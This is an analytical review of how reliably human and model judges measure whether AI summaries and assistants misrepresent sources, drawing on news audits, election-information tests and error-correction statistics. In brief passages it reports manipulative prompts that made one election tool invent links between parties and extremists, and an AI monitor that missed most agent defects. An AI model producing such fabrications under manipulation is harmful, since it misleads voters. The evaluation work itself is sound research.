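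The correlations are weak evidence that people average. The manual check of disputed sentences is stronger evidence that some text labeled "faithful" contains errors. Even excluding HaluEval, the reviewer confirmed that 37 of 51 disputed sentences were unfaithful.

Judging smaller units seems to help people assess faithfulness. In AggreFact-CNN, all five models flagged a sentence in only 2% of the summaries labelled faithful, the lowest share of the four collections. About 60% of its summaries come from projects such as FRANK, in which judges marked individual sentences or errors. The collections differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

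People can also miss an error within a single sentence. Zhang and colleagues used two collections in which people had labelled single sentences. A model split each sentence into claims, and the five judge models checked every claim. All five rejected at least one claim in 14% of the sentences that people had called faithful in one collection, and in 10% in the other. A reviewer looked at ten of these sentences from each collection and confirmed errors in four from the first and five from the second. This suggests that roughly 5% of the sentences people called faithful contain a false detail, although 20 cases are far too few for a precise estimate.

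Some of these details matter in politics. One sentence says that a resolution passed unanimously, but the source records only that "the ayes have it". Another says that a city will provide land for housing, when officials had only recommended approving the terms. Someone who knows how councils work would notice both differences, but a judge reading for the gist could easily miss them.

### Using models to find wrong labels

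Rechecking every label is expensive, so researchers have used models to decide which ones people should recheck. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 examples from each of four collections. When a group of models disagreed with the original label, two experts judged the example separately, without seeing either label, and then discussed any differences. The researchers found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong. In one case, the source names Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the original judge had rejected the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016".

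Depending on the collection, the experts sided with the models in 28% to 62% of the disputed cases. When the models were more than 95% confident, the experts sided with them over two-thirds of the time.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used a similar procedure on 1,749 examples from 14 collections. Four models judged each example. If one of them contradicted the original label, three more model judges assessed its written reasoning. The reasoning passed all three checks in 344 cases, which the researchers then reviewed, with two people examining each case. They decided that the original label was wrong in 117 cases (7% of all examples), that the model was wrong in 68, and that 159 (9%) were ambiguous. The two reviewers at first agreed on only 52% of the cases, but these cases had been selected because a model disputed the label.

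More than a third of the ambiguous cases involved missing or indirect information in the document. Another 30% involved wording with several meanings, 20% depended on outside knowledge, and 10% were about numerical precision, such as whether "1,000" is a faithful report of 1,000.3.

The corrections reduced the number of examples labelled unfaithful by about a fifth, from 869 to 693, as some were relabelled faithful and others were dropped as ambiguous. The number labelled faithful rose slightly, from 872 to 897. The new labels also changed the ranking of the nine detectors, and MiniCheck, a small specialized one, fell from second place to fifth.

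Both studies probably make models look somewhat better than they are. People rechecked only the labels that a model had disputed, so every correction moved a label towards a model's answer. If a model and the original judge had both missed the same false claim, nobody looked at it again. Nahum and colleagues found that models scored up to 15% better against the corrected labels, and part of that gain may come from rechecking only disputed labels. Seo and colleagues also had the examiners assess a model's argument instead of labelling the example from scratch, so a persuasive argument could have swayed them.

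Models can also disagree with a human label because they apply a stricter rule. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compares a model with human raters who judged interpretations of people's statements. The model marked down inferences that were "not explicitly stated", even when the raters thought them accurate. It gave top marks to interpretations that mostly repeated the speaker's topic, which the raters considered weak. When a model like this disagrees with a human label, researchers should first check whether the codebook allows the inference.

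### Comparison with political text

The table puts the faithfulness studies next to two studies of political text. All the figures are versions of kappa or alpha.

| Study | What people judged | Working alone | After discussion or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Whether a sentence is true to the article | 0.58 | – |
| Fabbri and colleagues, experts | Four qualities of a summary, from 1 to 5 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
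| Bao and colleagues | The worst error in a summary | As low as 0 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| Koupaee and colleagues | Whether a sentence is ambiguous | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Benoit and colleagues, experts | Whether a manifesto sentence is about economic policy, social policy or neither | 0.46 | – |
| Nakamura and colleagues, easier studies | Whether a concept is present | 0.61 | – |
| Nakamura and colleagues, harder studies | Whether a concept is present | 0.28 | – |

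Most of the agreement figures for people working alone lie between about 0.3 and 0.6 in both fields, but the studies differ too much for this to show that checking a summary is about as hard as coding a manifesto. Fabbri and colleagues' coefficient treats a 4 and a 5 as nearly the same, while most of the others count any mismatch as full disagreement. Bao and colleagues chose difficult summaries, and the students who worked with Nakamura had no training. Pagnoni and colleagues' figure is the only one from people who worked separately and judged nothing but faithfulness, sentence by sentence.

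Even that figure would not apply to a current model, because the summaries came from much older models. About 60% of those summaries contained an error, and kappa depends on how common errors are. Suppose two judges each catch 80% of unfaithful sentences, wrongly flag 5% of faithful ones, and make their mistakes independently. If 30% of the sentences are unfaithful, the judges agree on 84% of them and have a kappa of 0.59, close to what Pagnoni and colleagues found. If only 6% are unfaithful, as with GPT-5, the same judges agree on 89%, but their kappa is 0.37.

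## Audits of AI assistants in use

Researchers who test summaries usually give their judges the source document. Someone checking an assistant such as ChatGPT in ordinary use often has to find the source first, because the assistant searches the web, combines several pages and may not link to any of them. Most audits also check whether the answer is true, current and properly referenced, and their headline figures often combine these checks with fidelity to the source.

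### The EBU and BBC study

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 core news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and with each one the broadcaster asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's material where possible. The broadcasters' 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them.

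They rated each answer on five criteria:

- *Accuracy*, with a separate question about direct quotes.
- *Sourcing*, or whether the sources given support the claims.
- *Opinion and fact*, or whether the answer keeps the two apart.
- *Editorialization*, which means adding a point of view that the cited source doesn't contain.
- *Context*, or whether a reader who isn't an expert gets enough background.

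The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. They found significant issues with sourcing in 31% and with accuracy in 20%. The EBU concludes on its web page for the study that AI "routinely misrepresents news content". The Sofia Globe wrote in the headline of *Study*, its news report on the results, that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time".

An answer counts towards the 45% if it fails on any of the criteria, so it can be included because it left out background or gave no links. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and the EBU counted all of these, roughly 280, as having a significant sourcing issue. They made up about a third of all the answers with such an issue. Overall, 76% of Gemini's answers failed on at least one criterion, compared with between 30% and 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the 45% would be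 about 34%.

A missing link is a fault because readers can't check the answer, but the answer may still be faithful to its sources. Crediting the wrong source is more serious. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about fires in Los Angeles, Gemini listed the main causes "according to CBC News" and gave five sources, none of them from CBC. Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54% of its answers, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. The EBU suspects that the request to use a particular broadcaster may have prompted these claims. Ordinary users rarely make such requests, so they might see the problem less often.

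A narrower figure in the report comes much closer to measuring faithfulness. Of the 2,221 answers that used or referred to the broadcaster's own content, 15% had a significant inaccuracy in how they reproduced it, including errors in quotes. Some of these errors are beyond dispute. ChatGPT attributed a statement by Ukraine's economy minister to President Zelensky, although the cited article names the minister correctly. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk, and reported that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

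Even the 15% undercounts misrepresentation, because it leaves out opinions that assistants wrongly attributed to a broadcaster and misreadings of anyone else's pages. For instance, Gemini cited the White House for tariffs on "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page describes tariffs on Canada and Mexico as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

An answer can also be wrong because it follows its source. Copilot gave the BBC an answer that described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article supports that claim, but a reader who noticed its date would not conclude that a trial was under way in 2025. A journalist could reasonably record this either as an inaccurate use of BBC content or as an outdated answer that reproduces the BBC correctly.

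### Where a minor issue becomes significant

The journalists could rate an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion, or choose "don't know". For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that "would not materially mislead the reader", and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could. The table gives the share of answers with each rating, calculated from the report's counts. It also gives the lowest and highest rates of significant issues that any broadcaster recorded. The figures for quotes cover only answers that contained quotes, and those for editorialization cover only answers that used the broadcaster's content.

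| Criterion | Significant issues | Some issues | Significant issues, lowest to highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 17% | 31% | 8% to 40% (including quotes) |
| Direct quotes | 12% | 28% | 2% to 25% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 25% | 14% to 51% |
| Opinion and fact | 6% | 17% | 1% to 17% |
| Editorialization | 6% | 14% | 2% to 15% |
| Context | 14% | 31% | 4% to 24% |

On factual accuracy, 464 answers had significant issues and 840 had some issues. If slightly stricter journalists had moved one in five of the 840 up a level, the rate of significant issues would have been 23% instead of 17%. If more lenient ones had moved one in five of the 464 down, it would have been 14%. The overall figure depends even more on this boundary, rising from 45% to 81% when minor issues are counted as well as significant ones.

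Several of the report's examples are borderline. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that its article suggested he lacked "preparation". RTVE called this a very relevant nuance, but another editor might accept the wording. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to the phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change" because "positive" is a value judgement. The Swiss broadcaster SRF found that ChatGPT had cited one of its articles to claim that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary. The article says that the EU is reluctant to criticize Hungary, which the report describes as the opposite of ChatGPT's claim. The article doesn't support the claim, but both statements could be true, since the EU could be reluctant to criticize Hungary and still have raised concerns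 repeatedly.

Experts in other fields often disagree about how serious a fault is. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual points from peer reviews, some written by people and some by AI. Two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a point was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was, on a three-level scale. Much of that gap comes from the number of levels and from how common each answer was. After correction for chance, agreement was about equally low on both questions, with a kappa of 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. So grading severity may not be unusually unreliable.

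Judgements about missing context may be even less stable. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) tested narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. One annotator for each language labelled errors, and the researchers measured how consistently each annotator labelled repeated items. Kappa was between 0.56 and 0.72 for ungrammatical or clumsy wording but 0.04 for a "contextual gap", so the annotators hardly agreed with themselves about what was missing. Two annotators on a different task can't show how consistent journalists would be, but the result is a reason to treat the EBU's figures for context as less certain than those for quotes.

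Combining several criteria into one rate also combines their false alarms. If a journalist wrongly found a significant issue in 3% of faultless answers on each of five criteria, independently, about 14% of faultless answers would have at least one.

### How consistent the journalists were

The EBU took several steps to make the ratings consistent. Research specialists reviewed the wording of the questions. Coordinators gave the journalists written and video briefings that defined the ratings and, for every question, gave examples of the difference between "some issues" and "significant issues". The journalists had to explain each significant issue in writing. Teams at each broadcaster then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and was classified correctly, and the central team checked again.

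These checks should have removed many false alarms, including some of those in the 3% example. But the procedure didn't include a similar search for significant issues that the journalists had missed or rated as minor. Some misses are likely, because journalists said that reviewing a single answer could take several hours. The rechecks make it less likely that a few overzealous journalists account for the 45%, but they may have left the figure too low by the study's own standard.

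The rechecks can't show how often two journalists would have given the same answer the same rating. The EBU's report gives no agreement statistic, in its methodology appendix or elsewhere, and doesn't mention having a second journalist rate answers independently. Doing this for a sample would have taken little extra work. *NewsBench* (2026), a later evaluation of AI news reporting, shows that such figures can be useful. When independent experts judged the quality of the sources that AI systems used, alpha was 0.74 under the first guidelines and 0.82 after the researchers refined them. Those figures don't indicate how well the journalists in the EBU's study would have agreed, because judging the quality of a source is a different task from judging accuracy.

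The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each rated only about 118 answers, so some of that 41-point range is chance. But if all the journalists had been equally strict and the assistants equally good everywhere, the range across the 23 sets of ratings (the Finnish broadcaster rated answers in two languages) would typically have been about 18 points. The larger range is indirect evidence that the journalists' strictness, the assistants' quality, or both differed between broadcasters.

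The assistants may have been much worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have been much stricter. Answers in English were more likely to include links, and according to the report, different interpretations of the rating scale probably account for some of the variation. The data can't separate the two explanations because each broadcaster rated only the answers to its own prompts. Expert surveys of political parties have the same problem when experts place only their own country's parties, and the same remedy would work here. If all the newsrooms had also rated the same 20 translated answers, the EBU could have estimated how strict each one was.

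Uneven strictness would not overturn the main finding. Even the lowest rate, 26%, is high for a product that people use to follow the news, and it supports the EBU press release's claim that the failings were not isolated incidents. The assistants also made errors on simple questions. Journalists found a significant issue other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar.

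Comparing one newsroom's ratings across studies avoids some of the problem. The BBC rated 362 answers from the same four assistants in an earlier study and 237 in this one. The share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to put down to chance. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. Neither comparison is exact, because the questions changed and the BBC moved from paid to free versions of some assistants.

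The study's figures describe the free assistants of mid-2025, when ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, and can't show how often current assistants misrepresent the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's page about the project, says the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026 the EBU was still using the 2025 figures at a United Nations event on AI governance, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

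### AI tools that report party positions

Auditors can avoid grading severity by asking questions with a fixed set of answers. The German voting advice application Wahl-O-Mat provides such questions, because each party officially agrees, disagrees or remains neutral on its policy statements. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) used the 38 statements for the 2025 federal election to test two AI tools that describe party positions to voters. Wahl.Chat, which runs on GPT-4, differed from the party's official answer in 25% of cases. WAHLWEISE, which runs on Meta's Llama, did so in more than half.

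A tool that chose at random among the three answers would differ from the official answer 67% of the time, so WAHLWEISE's performance was closer to guessing than to Wahl.Chat's. When the researchers gave it simple manipulative prompts, it also invented links between parties and right-wing extremists. No reading of any manifesto could justify such claims, although the test doesn't show how often ordinary voters would see them.

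Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' official positions 25% of the time, but the errors were mostly mild. Dormuth and colleagues asked about five parties and worded each question in two ways, which produced 380 answers. Only 21 of these (5.5%) were the opposite of the official position. In the other 74 or so mismatches, either the party or the tool was neutral and the other was not. One of the two wordings asked only whether the party agreed or not, without offering a neutral answer, so a party that had officially stayed neutral would produce a mismatch whenever the tool answered the question as asked.

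The mismatches didn't clearly favour one side of politics. Wahl.Chat differed most often from the positions of the Greens (32%) and least often from those of the right-wing AfD (21%). It reversed the positions of the centre-right CDU and FDP most often, but only six times each, compared with an average of about four per party.

The larger difficulty is that the official answers are an imperfect test of faithfulness. Wahl.Chat's stated purpose is to give answers based on the parties' election programmes, but the reference labels come from the parties' answers to a questionnaire. If a party's programme and its questionnaire answer differ, a tool that reads the programme perfectly will be marked wrong. The programme may also not address the statement at all, in which case the tool should report that instead of guessing. Dormuth and colleagues' figures do not separate these cases from real misreadings.

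In their example of the FDP and home heating, Wahl.Chat apparently found relevant passages but drew the wrong conclusion from them. The party officially agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat answered that the FDP favours climate-friendly heating, "technological openness" and carbon trading, and inferred that it might oppose heating with fossil fuels alone. But a party can promote one technology without wanting to ban another, and in German politics "technological openness" usually means leaving the choice to the owner. With one wording of the question, the tool only suggested that the party could be opposed, but with the other it put a flat "No" in front of the same text.

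Facial recognition at railway stations is a harder case. Wahl.Chat gave contradictory answers about the AfD's position, depending on how the question was asked. It replied once that the AfD rejects facial recognition because the party wants to keep surveillance to the necessary minimum, and once that the AfD wants modern search technology and electronic surveillance for the federal police, which could include facial recognition. At least one of these answers is wrong. If the programme contains both demands and never mentions facial recognition, two human coders could disagree in the same way, and the faithful answer would be that the programme doesn't make the party's position clear.

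Comparing WAHLWEISE with Wahl.Chat gives a rough limit on how much of the problem the questionnaire can explain. Both tools answered from party documents and were checked against the same official positions. If programmes and official positions differ enough that even a perfect reader would sometimes be wrong, that reader's error rate would probably be no higher than Wahl.Chat's 25%. At least half of WAHLWEISE's mismatches would then be due to the tool itself. This argument is uncertain because Wahl.Chat could also search the web and may have found official positions there. A better test would be to have political scientists predict the parties' official answers from the programmes alone and count how often they were wrong.

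Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, removed the gap in another way. In the German and Dutch questionnaires, parties explain their official answers in a short text. The researchers had a model rewrite each explanation to open with a clear statement of the party's position, then asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash to describe the position from the rewritten text. Because the party wrote the explanation to justify its official answer, the explanation should rarely conflict with that answer.

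The researchers also made the evidence worse in several ways. The scores below are averages for the German election. They combine faithfulness, impartiality and how well the model's certainty matched the evidence, so subtracting a score from 100% doesn't give a rate of misrepresentation.

| Evidence given to the models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 97% |
| Clear explanation among irrelevant passages | Within 1 point of 97% |
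| An opposing party's position in place of the real one | Within 1 point of 97% |
| No relevant explanation | 86% |
| Vague explanation | 85% |
| Explanation plus a contradictory passage | 80% |

These models rarely made mistakes when given a clear passage. They did worse when they should have reported that the evidence was missing or unclear, which is also where human coders disagree most. This suggests that many of Wahl.Chat's mismatches arose because it didn't find a clear passage or because the programme didn't contain one. But the models in the later test are also newer, which must account for some of the difference.

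Peters and colleagues found that the failures varied with the party's name and the language of the answer, which they attribute to the models' prior associations with the parties. The experiments with changed party names showed the same weakness in human coders. In *Polistemics*, three smaller models did the judging by majority vote, so any mistakes that most of them shared would have affected the scores.

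### Questions about voting rules

Voters also ask assistants when to register and where to vote. The right answer is usually a date or a rule, so two careful checkers should seldom disagree. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of seven assistants that the nonprofit commissioned before the US midterm elections. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step.

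Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, an error that can't be excused as disagreement between readers.

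The companies objected more to how the test was run than to how the answers were interpreted. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that, according to Anthropic, some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit responded that it had got comparable results on the ordinary website.

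The 13.9% measures truth, not faithfulness, so it would include an answer that accurately repeats last year's deadline from an old county web page. The test is good evidence that assistants gave voters wrong information, but it doesn't show how often they misread what they found.

Auditors have to rely on judgement again when they look beyond stated facts. In September, Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* on a study that found nearly a third of the assistants' voting answers "incomplete or outdated". That is more than twice the October figure, and at least part of the difference could come from counting incomplete answers. Two checkers who agree on every deadline can still disagree about whether an answer should have mentioned postal votes.

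Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* shows the same problem with British rules. The fact-checking charity put questions to leading assistants every day for ten weeks and compared the answers to 22 of the questions with its own benchmark answers. Many of the answers were reliable, but some assistants presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An answer that presents an English rule this way is wrong for a reader in Scotland. For a reader in England, it is correct but lacks a caveat, so its rating depends on whether the benchmark requires one.

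Multiple-choice questions remove nearly all of this judgement. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used them to test chatbots on the news, with five options per question. This format is less realistic, since users don't supply the possible answers. When the researchers had the chatbots answer freely on one day's questions, accuracy dropped by 16% to 17%. Fixed answers can also be wrong, and the researchers had to correct four of theirs.

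### How often people misreport their sources

None of these audits had judges rate human-written answers alongside the assistants' answers. The EBU's report acknowledges that all media organizations sometimes make errors of the kind it studied, but gives no rate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* states that its accuracy figures therefore can't be compared with human performance.

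The study of audio description included human-written texts, and the annotators found substantially fewer errors in them than in the AI's descriptions. But the Italian annotator never gave the top rating to anything, including the work of professionals. Without the human-written texts, a reader might have blamed the missing top ratings on the AI.

The best-known figures on human errors come from medical journals, where researchers check whether cited articles support the statements that cite them. They call a failure a quotation error, even if the statement is a paraphrase. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 quotations, Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas found that about 17% of the quotations were wrong and about 8% had major errors. Their 2015 estimates were higher, at about 25% and 12%, but they found no clear improvement over time in the newer analysis.

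These rates are per quotation, while the EBU's 15% is per answer, and an answer can use a source several times. If 8% of quotations have a major error and the errors are independent, about 15% of texts with two quotations will have at least one major error, and about 34% of texts with five will. So an assistant that made major errors as often as medical authors do could reach the EBU's figure with only two quotations per answer.

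Given the medical figures, a rate of 15% isn't, by itself, evidence of a fault peculiar to machines. But the comparison doesn't show that the assistants were as careful as people. Medical authors cite long technical papers, often from memory or from another author's citation, while the assistants were reporting on news articles written for the public. The checkers in the medical studies also had their own definitions of a major error, and their results varied widely. Journalists answering the same questions from their own newsroom's articles might make far fewer mistakes.

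The EBU could have compared the assistants with reporters directly by having reporters answer some of the 30 questions and mixing their answers, unlabelled, with the assistants' answers. If the journalists rating them had found significant misrepresentation in 3% of the reporters' answers, the assistants' rate of 15% would have been five times as high. With a rate of 12% for reporters, the assistants' 15% might have reflected strict rating, or errors common in newsrooms, nearly as much as a problem with AI.

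## How judge disagreement changes a claim of misrepresentation

The EBU and BBC study reported how many answers its journalists flagged, but not how often two journalists would have agreed. Suppose another audit finds that judges flag 20% of an assistant's answers as misrepresenting their sources. The true share could be well below or above 20%, depending on how often the judges agree and which mistakes they tend to make.

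### From agreement to judge error

In the simplest case, two judges mark each answer faithful or unfaithful. Each judge is wrong with probability *e*, whether or not the answer is faithful, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate *A* is

*A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

If the judges are right more often than wrong, this gives

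*e* = [1 − √(2*A* − 1)] / 2

For agreement of 85%, the error rate *e* is about 8%. Grimmer and colleagues estimate that independent coders who agree on 81% of documents are each 90% accurate, counting only the documents that both coders get right. With two labels, coders also agree when both are wrong, so the exact accuracy is 89.4%.

The flags include most of the unfaithful answers and some of the faithful ones. Working backwards from the flag rate gives

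true rate = (flag rate − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction for a judge who errs equally often in both directions. Epidemiologists use the general version to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The table applies the correction to a flag rate of 20%.

| Agreement between two judges | Error rate of each judge | True rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
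| 95% | 3% | 18% | 90% |
| 85% | 8% | 14% | 65% |
| 70% | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| 68% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Two judges who each flagged a fifth of the answers at random would agree on 68% of them on average, so at that level of agreement kappa is zero. With the same share flagged, kappa is 0.06 when agreement is 70% and 0.53 when it is 85%.

When flags are rare, many of them can be wrong even if judges agree on almost every answer. If judges flag 5% of answers and agree on 95%, the true rate of misrepresentation is 2.6%, so about half of the flags are mistakes.

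The formula can also give a negative rate. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain that the assumed error rates must then be wrong for the population under study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative results with zero. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar and wrongly matched about 3% of the dissimilar pairs. If it matched 3% of the pairs in a new set, false matches alone could explain that result, but some of the matches could still be real.

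### Judges who miss more than they invent

Judges of faithfulness probably don't err equally in both directions. A tired reader can easily overlook a false detail, but to flag an answer a judge normally has to point to something wrong. Write *c* for the share of unfaithful answers that a judge catches and *f* for the share of faithful answers that the judge wrongly flags. The general correction is

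true rate = (flag rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Suppose that judges catch 70% of unfaithful answers and wrongly flag 2% of faithful ones. If 26% of answers are unfaithful, the judges will correctly flag about 18% of all answers and wrongly flag about 1.5%. In total they will flag about 20%, which is lower than the true rate of 26%.

Two such judges would agree on 86% of answers if they erred independently. An auditor who saw a flag rate of 20% and agreement of about 85% therefore couldn't tell whether the true rate was 14% or 26%. If two equally good judges each flag 20% of answers, agree on 85% and err independently, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 32%. At 12%, the judges catch every unfaithful answer but wrongly flag 9% of faithful ones. At 32%, they never flag a faithful answer but miss more than a third of the unfaithful ones. An auditor can learn from the agreement rate that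 the flag rate is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low.

In an extreme case from *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge monitoring agents that carry out transactions for customers caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one set it reported no defects, although human reviewers had confirmed 23, and no correction can recover those defects from a flag rate of zero.

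### Misreadings that judges share

The calculations so far assume that judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 10 of 100 answers misrepresent their sources, and both judges flag them. Another 10 are faithful but contain a phrase that both judges misread, so they flag those too. The judges agree on all 100 answers, so the formula estimates their error rate as zero and leaves the measured rate of misrepresentation at 20%, although the true rate is 10%. Judges can also miss the same error, as when 97 of 100 people accepted the invented words "said the report" in the example about hospital beds.

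Medical researchers have the same problem when two tests rely on the same biology. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring this dependence between tests can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy and the disease's prevalence. As a remedy, Lewis and Torgerson describe adding a term to the model for the extra agreement. But researchers need more data to estimate each added term.

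AI judges share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model judges choose the better of two responses, and compared their choices with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The number of independent judges who would provide as much information is

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation]

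These ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. If the correlation between judges stayed the same, adding more would never raise that number to five. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The judges were given a different task, so the exact figures may not apply to judging faithfulness.

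An auditor who counts ten judges' votes on 100 answers as 1,000 separate observations will be overconfident. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 pairs of responses and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. On one type of question, counting every vote separately gave a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair was treated as one observation.

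It is hard to find out why judges share a misreading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists five possible causes: overly literal reading, unwritten conventions, similar training, reluctance to give top marks, and disagreement among the human raters. It concludes that its data can't separate them.

### What a third judge and an expert add

With two judges, each answer has one of four patterns of flags. The four counts must add up to the total, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: the true rate, plus *c* and *f* for each judge. Lewis and Torgerson point out that a third test gives seven independent counts for seven unknowns, so researchers can estimate all the unknowns without knowing which cases are positive.

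The third judge can separate the two explanations of the 20% flag rate, which are that the judges err equally in both directions or that they are cautious. In 1,000 answers, any two judges would flag about 125 of the same answers under the first explanation and 128 under the second, which is too close to tell apart. All three would flag about 110 of the same answers under the first and 89 under the second. An audit of 100 answers would be too small, since the expected counts would be 11 and 9. The method also fails if the third judge shares the others' misreadings.

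Experts can estimate *c* and *f* directly by checking a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers. Rechecking only the flagged answers, as the EBU did, would leave *c* unknown.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how uncertainty about the judge's error rates carries over into the corrected rate. Suppose experts check 50 faithful and 50 unfaithful answers and find the judge wrong about 8% of the time on each kind. If the judge then flags 20% of 1,000 new answers, the corrected rate is 14%, and the paper's variance formula gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 23%. If the error rates were known exactly, the interval would run from 11% to 17%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from *f*, the rate at which the judge flags faithful answers, because most answers are faithful and a small change in *f* adds or removes many flags.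 The experts should therefore spend more of their time on faithful answers.

Lee and colleagues assume that people can settle which label is correct. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that people usually can, because other researchers can't reproduce a professor's ruling or a group's consensus from the written rules. Grimmer and colleagues still think an imperfect expert is useful, because knowing that one coder is more accurate than another narrows the range of possible totals. Experts can serve this purpose in an audit too, if they give their first answers independently and write down the rule behind each final decision.

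The experts also have to check each assistant separately. Suppose that assistant X misrepresents its sources in 22% of answers and assistant Y in 20%. Y's errors are more obvious, so the judge catches 90% of them but only 70% of X's. It also wrongly flags 2% of faithful answers from each. The judge therefore flags 17% of X's answers and 20% of Y's, which wrongly makes Y look worse. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on X gives 22% for X and 26% for Y, which widens the gap.

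Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. On biology questions, the difference *c* − *f* for one judge was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with another's. The correction divides by this difference, so it magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates when the judge is poor. In some cases the corrected comparison gave the wrong direction with high confidence.

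An auditor who reports uncertainty honestly may be left without a clear finding. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the interval for the corrected difference between two conditions ran from −15 to +20 percentage points, so either condition could have been higher. In another, changing seven of 600 labels would have removed the difference.

### Why high agreement does not protect totals

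Grimmer and colleagues show that coders who favour neither label can still distort a total. In their example, 70% of documents belong in one category and 30% in another. A coder who is right 80% of the time on both kinds will put 62% in the first category, and one who is right 90% of the time will put 66% there. Both underestimate the larger category because they wrongly move more documents out of it than into it. For the same reason, a judge that errs at the same rate whether or not a fault is present will overestimate how often a rare fault occurs.

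Grimmer and colleagues propose reporting an interval instead of the coders' average. They assume that coders are right when they agree and that one of them is right when they differ, then search for every total that could have produced the coders' labels. In the example, the interval runs from 70% to 76%, so the coders' average of 64% lies outside it.

They then applied the method to 121 news stories that two coders had labelled with 88% agreement. The coders put 11% and 12% of the stories in the category for economic inequality. The method gave an interval of 7% to 12% for this share, which widened to between 0% and 19% once they allowed for the small sample. In another application, two coders had labelled US Senate speeches with 83% agreement. Ignoring the coders' errors understated by about 9% how often senators taunted the other party.

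Disagreement over labels can also change how systems rank. Grimmer and colleagues took published results for systems that classify the sentiment of short phrases and simulated replacing the reference labels with other people's. When the new labels matched 80% of the old ones, the top system stayed first in only 77% of simulations.

Their intervals can miss the true value when the method's assumptions are false. If coders share a misreading, for example, they will agree on a wrong label. The method also assumes that each coder is equally accurate on every category. In one simulation that violated this assumption and had one coder better than the other, the interval contained the true value only 65% of the time. Judges who miss many unfaithful answers but rarely flag faithful ones violate the same assumption, so an audit should estimate the two error rates separately.

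### Bounds for texts with no single answer

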